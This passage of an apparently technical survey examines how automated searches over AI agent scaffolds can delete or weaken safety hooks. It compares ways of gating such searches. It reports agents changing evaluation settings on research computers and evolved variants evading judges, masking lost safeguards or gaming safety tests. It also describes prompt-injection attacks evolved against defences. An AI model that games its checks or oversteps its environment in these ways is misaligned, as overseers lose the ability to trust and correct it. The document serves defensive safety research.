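It isn't always obvious from the text which parts to freeze. GEPA's changes to a note template weakened the rules next to it, though the template doesn't look like a safeguard. Freezing too much is also a problem, since the search can't improve a frozen part even when the original is bad.

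An agent's behaviour can also change even when a rule's text is fixed, because the rule's effect depends on the surrounding text and the model. Code outside the agent avoids this problem, but it can enforce only some kinds of rule.

### Rules that a runtime check cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a program can enforce if it has to decide on each action before the action happens. The program should stop every violation and never interfere with a run that follows the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation becomes final at some definite point:

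$$x\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists n\;\forall y:\;x_{\le n}\,y\notin P$$

Here P is the set of allowed runs, x is a run that breaks the rule, x≤n is its first n actions, and y is any continuation. In words, after some number of actions, nothing the agent does later can make the run acceptable. The program must also be able to detect that point from the actions so far.

A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not meet them. If the check allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but the check can't detect this because a confirmation could always come later. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. An engineer can instead require confirmation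 before payment, which a check can enforce.

Other rules depend on a judgment that may be wrong. For example, a check that stops an agent from e-mailing personal data to strangers has to recognize personal data. Ray shows that for a given miss rate and given information about an action, the false alarm rate can't go below a certain minimum. Combining several judges doesn't lower that minimum unless they bring new information. Even when the miss rate is low, the chance that at least one violation gets through grows with the number of attempts.

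A scaffold search makes the judge's miss rate harder to estimate. Engineers can set the judge's threshold using examples of past violations, and Ray describes a way to do this that guarantees a chosen miss rate on average, though sometimes only by blocking everything. The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the examples, but the search keeps changing the agent that produces the violations. If a blocked action lowers the score, the search may even come to favour wordings that the judge misses, without changing the judge. Engineers would therefore have to remeasure the miss rate on the evolved agent's actions, with the check switched on because blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next.

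### When the boundary fails

All of this assumes that the agent can't get out of its container or into the grader's. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that agents changed evaluation settings on its own research computers in July 2026. A search that runs for weeks gives many versions of an agent the chance to find a gap. An engineer can look for gaps by repeating the dummy-file test for a protected folder, with the dummy file placed among the grader's files.

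## Making safety a condition of selection

An engineer can also leave the hooks editable and change what the loop rewards. Besides counting solved tasks, the loop can run trap tasks like those in AppWorld and OpsSim and count how often the agent does harm. How much protection this gives depends on how the loop combines the harm count with task success and how many trap tasks it runs.

### Combining harm with task success

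Suppose a scaffold has a hook that asks for permission before risky commands, and a search has produced three changed versions of it.

| Version | Tasks solved | Trap tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, with the hook | 60% | 2% |
| Hook deleted | 75% | 10% |
| Better file viewer, hook kept | 66% | 2% |
| Permission needed for every command | 20% | 0% |

The simplest rule subtracts a penalty. If s is the percentage of tasks solved and h the percentage of trap tasks ending in harm, the loop ranks versions by

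$$s-\lambda h$$

With λ = 1, the version without the hook scores highest, at 65, compared with 64 for the file viewer and 58 for the parent. It scores below the file viewer only when λ is above 1.125, and below its parent only when λ is above 1.875. A gate that compares each child with its parent would therefore still accept it at λ = 1.5.

A loop that averages harm over all its tasks needs a much larger penalty. If only a tenth of the tasks are traps, the 8 points of added harm shrink to 0.8, and λ has to exceed 18.75 before the variant with the deletion scores below its parent. So and colleagues had the same problem with a gate that tolerated up to 10 points of added harm over a whole batch. Since about a tenth of the tasks were traps, the gate allowed almost any increase in harm on them, and two of six OpsSim loops ended unprotected.

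A veto rejects a version for causing harm, however many tasks it solves. A strict veto would leave only the version that asks permission for everything, since all the others cause some harm. A more practical veto rejects a version only if it causes harm on a task where its parent did none. This rejects the deletion if the tests reveal the harm, and the file viewer then wins on score. But it can also reject a version by chance. If the file viewer and its parent each cause harm at random 2% of the time, the file viewer has about a 70% chance of causing harm on at least one of 60 trap tasks where its parent did none.

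If safety ranks before score, the loop compares harm first and uses solved tasks only to break ties, so the version that solves 20% of the tasks wins. Real defences can also trade usefulness for safety. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of protecting agents from instructions hidden in e-mails and web pages. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, a defence called CaMeL stopped all 560 attacks, but the agent completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks.

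The loop can also score safety and tasks solved separately, and discard a version only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The remaining versions form the Pareto front. Here only the parent is discarded, because the version with the file viewer is equally safe and solves more tasks. The version without the hook stays and can still become a parent.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) used this kind of search on coding agents. The best of 15 new versions improved functionality by 13.3 points and security by 20.0 points on the search tasks, though picking the best of 15 probably inflates the gain. Selecting on safety alone made the agent more secure on tasks it then failed to solve.

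A Pareto front has no minimum standard, so Wang and colleagues add one for usefulness. A version that solves too few ordinary tasks stays in their archive as a warning but cannot become a parent. A similar minimum for safety would suit the DGM. A version without its permission check could stay in the archive but could not become a parent.

### Penalties that adjust and rules that don't

Choosing λ in advance is difficult because the engineer doesn't know how much a future deletion will gain. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, let it change during a search over prompts. The engineer sets a limit τ for each kind of cost, and after each round the loop updates that cost's weight:

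$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\beta\,(h-\tau)$$

Here h is the average cost of the leading versions, and β sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while h is above the limit and falls while h is below it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose the limit in the example is 5%, h comes from the top version alone, β is 0.1 per percentage point of harm, and λ starts at 1. The version without the hook leads with 10% harm, so λ rises to 1.5 and the file viewer takes the lead. Its harm of 2% is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 per round. After two rounds λ is 0.9, and the version without the hook leads again. The result can therefore depend on when the search stops, and an engineer still has to check the final version against the limit.

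Dong and colleagues tested three areas of a customer-service benchmark with two models each. A variant of CAPO, which adjusts the weights, met every limit in all six combinations, while each method with fixed weights or a Pareto front did so in at most one. The researchers warn that CAPO does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

An agent's average score can rise even if it fails a few important tests that its parent passed. *SAGE* (2026) compares parent and child task by task and gives losses more weight than gains. If a loss counted four times as much as a gain, a child that solved eight more tasks but failed two safety tests its parent had passed would no longer come out ahead.

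LinkedIn uses hard constraints in a deployed system. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search over a support agent's prompts. In each generation, the search keeps the best prompts, blends pairs of them and mutates the results. Before selecting parents, it filters out prompts that break business rules or scores them zero. In the example above, the version without the hook would score 0 instead of 75, so no gain in solved tasks could get it selected.

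This works only if the system detects a violation. A check that looks for the rule's text would pass a prompt that keeps the rule and adds a conflicting instruction, as GEPA's note templates did. After the search, LinkedIn also puts new prompts through regression checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

In a two-week trial on live traffic, the new system beat the original agent by 9.0 percentage points on the share of questions that users resolved without staff and by 30.6 points on routing accuracy. The trial changed the prompts, document retrieval and evaluation all at once. The trial shows that a search with hard constraints can be useful in production, but these figures don't measure how often the agent broke a business rule.

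### How many trap tasks a veto needs

If a deletion causes new harm in a share h of trap tasks, a veto that tests k independent trap tasks notices it with probability

$$1-(1-h)^k$$

After a masked deletion, harm occurs in at most 5% of trap runs. A 40-task batch contains four trap tasks on average, so the probability that such a batch reveals the deletion is at most 0.19.

| New harm | Chance that four trap tasks reveal it | Trap tasks for an 80% chance |
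|---|---|---|
| 42% | 89% | 3 |
| 10% | 34% | 16 |
| 5% | 19% | 32 |
| 1.6% | 6% | 100 |
| 0.8% | 3% | about 200 |

The top row is close to the average for deletions that left an AppWorld scaffold unprotected, and 1.6% is the average for masked deletions. So and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a gate to reject any child that caused new harm in its batch. The gate detected new harm in 14 of 18 deletions that exposed the agent to the trap, but in only 2 of 29 masked deletions. One of the six loops still ended unprotected.

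Even without masking, a small test can miss harm if it lacks the relevant kind of trap. In the OpsSim variant where each kind of trap had exactly one safeguard, deleting a safeguard caused harm only on its own kind of trap. A batch with four trap tasks often didn't include that kind, and five of six loops with the batch veto ended unprotected. When So and colleagues raised the share of trap tasks from 10% to 30% and then 50%, the number of unprotected loops fell to two and then one.

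A larger penalty can't make up for missing tests. Using the decisions recorded in their loops, So and colleagues worked out which deletions a gate would have accepted under various penalties for harm in the batch.

| Deletions accepted | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | Infinite λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, exposing | 42% | 29% | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| AppWorld, masked | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
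| OpsSim at three steps, exposing | 75% | 70% | 42% | 30% | 26% |
| OpsSim at three steps, masked | 78% | 79% | 79% | 78% | 77% |

In OpsSim, a penalty of 1 had little effect because the deletions let agents solve so many more tasks. But even an infinite penalty let through a quarter of the exposing deletions, because the penalty applies only when the batch shows harm.

So and colleagues also tried a much larger audit. Whenever a child beat its parent on task success, they ran the child twice on 60 trap tasks and rejected it if harm exceeded 5% or any new harm appeared. No AppWorld loop ended unprotected. In the OpsSim variant without overlapping safeguards, the audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted.

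With overlapping safeguards, however, the audit kept the agent safe but did not preserve its backup safeguards. Five of the six final AppWorld scaffolds had a margin of 1, so losing one more safeguard could allow the harm. A larger sample wouldn't help the audit detect this problem, because the agent is in fact safe with the current model.

### Removing each safeguard in turn

A test has to remove safeguards to detect the loss of a backup. A gate built by So and colleagues deletes one safeguard at a time from each changed scaffold and runs what remains on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the change only if harm stays at or below 5% in every case and the changed scaffold also beats its parent on task success. Software engineers use a similar method called mutation testing, in which they break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

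Suppose the loop proposes deleting the account check in AppWorld. The owner label, the matching rule and the general ban would remain, and any two of these keep harm below 5% with DeepSeek, so the gate can accept the deletion. If the loop instead proposes deleting the owner label, one of the remaining pairs is the account check and the general ban. That pair allows harm in 5.8% of runs, so the gate should refuse.

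One loop accepted this deletion anyway, because 30 runs give only a rough estimate. A scaffold that causes harm 10% of the time still has an 18% chance of passing. Overall, 4 of the gate's 22 decisions in AppWorld were mistaken acceptances. The table compares this gate with the others over six loops each.

| Gate in AppWorld | Trap runs used to check harm | Unprotected loops | Average final margin | Misuse after switching to Qwen3-30B |
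|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Batch veto | about 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| One safeguard removed at a time | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test on success | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Removing safeguards in turn took 1,228 runs over the six loops, about as many as the large audit. The resulting scaffolds were much safer with the weaker model, and task success was no lower than with the greedy gate. The significance test kept even more of the safeguards here, but not in OpsSim at three steps, where deletions brought large real gains.

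The gate that removes each safeguard in turn kept all six loops protected even there, but its final scaffolds completed only 65% of the ordinary tickets, compared with 100% for the greedy gate. Keeping a backup meant keeping three safeguards, and following them used steps the agent needed for the task.

The gate can also miss wording changes that weaken a safeguard. In all three loops where DeepSeek could rewrite the scaffold freely, the gate let the matching rule become weaker. The test checks whether the remaining safeguards are enough when one is missing, and strong safeguards can make up for a weak one in every combination tested.

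A language model that reviews each edit could fill part of this gap. When So and colleagues replayed the edits to safety text from their free-rewriting loops, they found that a veto by such a judge would have blocked 27 of the 29 that relaxed a check. The judge would have helped little in the GEPA runs, where it missed the harmful note templates.

### Searches that try to strengthen hooks

If the loop measures safety, it can also look for better hooks. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, divide a scaffold's safety measures into a system prompt, a bank of rules, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy for tool use. After each round, a language model reads the failures, decides which of these parts was responsible and proposes a limited edit to it. The loop accepts the new version only if

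$$S(H')>S(H)\quad\text{and}\quad U(H')\ge U(H)$$

where S measures safety and U usefulness. A deletion that only solves more tasks fails this test because safety has to rise. Noise can still get an edit through. If chance moved the two measurements independently, an edit with no real effect would pass about a quarter of the time.

The search ran for 20 rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. It used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, each in one normal and five attacked forms. Qu and colleagues kept 185 other tasks for the final test.

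| Scaffold | Successful attacks | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Starting safety measures | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| After the search | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |

Most of the reduction in attacks came from safety measures the researchers had written before the search began. The search mainly made those measures less obstructive. The evolved scaffold also lowered the harm score on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, from 19.8% to 9.8%.

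GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged safety on Agent-SafetyBench, so the search could have learned to satisfy that model's safety judgments. The AgentHarm result makes this less worrying, because GPT-4o judged it. The benchmark's definition of harm also limits how sensible a hook can be. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The benchmark counts installing the app as unsafe, so the search wrote a rule that allows recommendations but blocks installation, even though some users would consider the task failed if the app isn't installed.

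*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines minimum standards with a score. Its loop edits either a safety prompt or a bank of short written procedures, and tests the versions before and after each edit on the same tasks. It first rejects any edit that lets new attacks succeed, makes the agent more helpful with harmful requests or makes it much less useful. It then ranks the remaining edits by a score that includes both safety and task success.

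The full method also trains the model's weights, but Mao and colleagues tested the scaffold changes separately with the model frozen. Here are the results for the evolved procedures, with the starting scaffold's figure first:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 2.4% → 0.9% | 13.4% → 2.0% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks solved | 59.8% → 65.0% | 44.3% → 49.5% |
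| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 6.9% → 4.4% | 19.6% → 5.8% |
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks solved | 15.0% → 18.3% | 20.0% → 15.0% |
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 56.5 → 16.8 | 35.0 → 15.2 |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks | 83.1 → 77.5 | 43.6 → 50.5 |

Safety improved in every comparison, while usefulness fell in two of the six. The drop on AgentDyn was only three of its 60 ordinary tasks. The loop's minimum standards applied to its own simulated tasks, so they couldn't prevent losses on these outside benchmarks. Both models are small, and AgentDojo's attacks rarely succeeded against the first one even before the search.

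Neither study measured how often a search with these rules deletes a working hook. They show that a loop can improve safety overall, but an overall gain can hide the loss of a particular safeguard.

### Gaming the safety test

Once safety affects selection, the search also favors anything that makes an agent look safe. Measuring harm outside the scaffold prevents tampering like that in the DGM's detector experiment, but the search can still adapt to the particular traps used in selection.

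Selecting for safety can also favor versions that were just lucky in testing. Suppose each of ten versions really causes harm in 5% of trap tasks, and the loop tests each on 30. There is a 91% chance that at least one causes no harm in its tests, and a loop that prefers safer versions would choose it.

Some systems inspect edits for signs of gaming before they test them. SHE checks for unsupported restrictions and superficial safety gains. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model to reject edits that copy test questions and their answers into the scaffold. But the shortcuts that Zhu and colleagues studied work on a whole benchmark and need not contain a copied answer. In their survey, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's behaviour before and after an edit on a fixed set of probes. If the agent is just as useful but gains wider access to tools or stops asking for required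 confirmation, the system should narrow the edit, quarantine it or send it for review.

Fixed probes become less informative as the search adapts to them, so Wang and colleagues also evolve the attacks in *Evolution Under Fire*. Their first search cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 50.4% to 3.0% with GPT-4o-mini. A second search then looked for new attacks on scaffolds that had resisted the old ones, and kept an attack only if it succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task. The researchers replayed 82 such attacks on four scaffolds, and 43 worked against all four. The low rate on the original attacks had therefore overstated the scaffolds' security. Feeding the new attacks back into the search produced more scaffolds with very low attack success rates than continuing without them.

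Trap tasks that the loop never uses give a fairer estimate. If the lucky version from the example above were run on 60 fresh trap tasks, it would have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once. This protection weakens with repeated use, because the final test becomes part of the selection. If the engineer resumes the search after every failure and submits another version with the same true harm rate, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 15 versions passes without causing any harm.

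It therefore helps to fix the conditions for release before the search begins, including how many attempts are allowed. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system in which every new capability must pass tests written before the capability itself. All earlier tests run again on each change, so a new feature can't pass if it breaks an older guarantee. For a scaffold search, the release tests could include removing each safeguard in turn. With four safeguards and 60 trap tasks, this takes 240 runs, which is practical once at release even if it is too many for every generation.

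Soni also tests the checker by giving it deliberately faulty versions, such as one in which an action bypasses the permission system. A checker that passes a faulty version can't be trusted. The same idea applies to trap tasks. If deleting every safeguard produces no harm, perhaps because the model avoids the harm on its own, a clean result is little evidence that the hooks work.

In Soni's system, changes that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically, while changes that loosen it always need a person's approval. Software can classify these changes because they are made to simple rules, such as the risk level at which the system notifies someone. Lowering that level from 0.80 to 0.59 clearly makes the policy stricter. Changes to free text are harder to classify. DeepSeek's rewritten account check, which applied only when the owner seemed uncertain, looked like a clarification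 but was weaker in practice.

The evidence for the whole approach is limited because Soni wrote both the system and its tests, and the exhaustive check that no action bypasses permission covers 291 states of a simplified model, not the learned parts of the system. The rule about loosening also means that an unattended system can only become more cautious, so without a minimum for solved tasks it could end up like the version that asks permission for every command.
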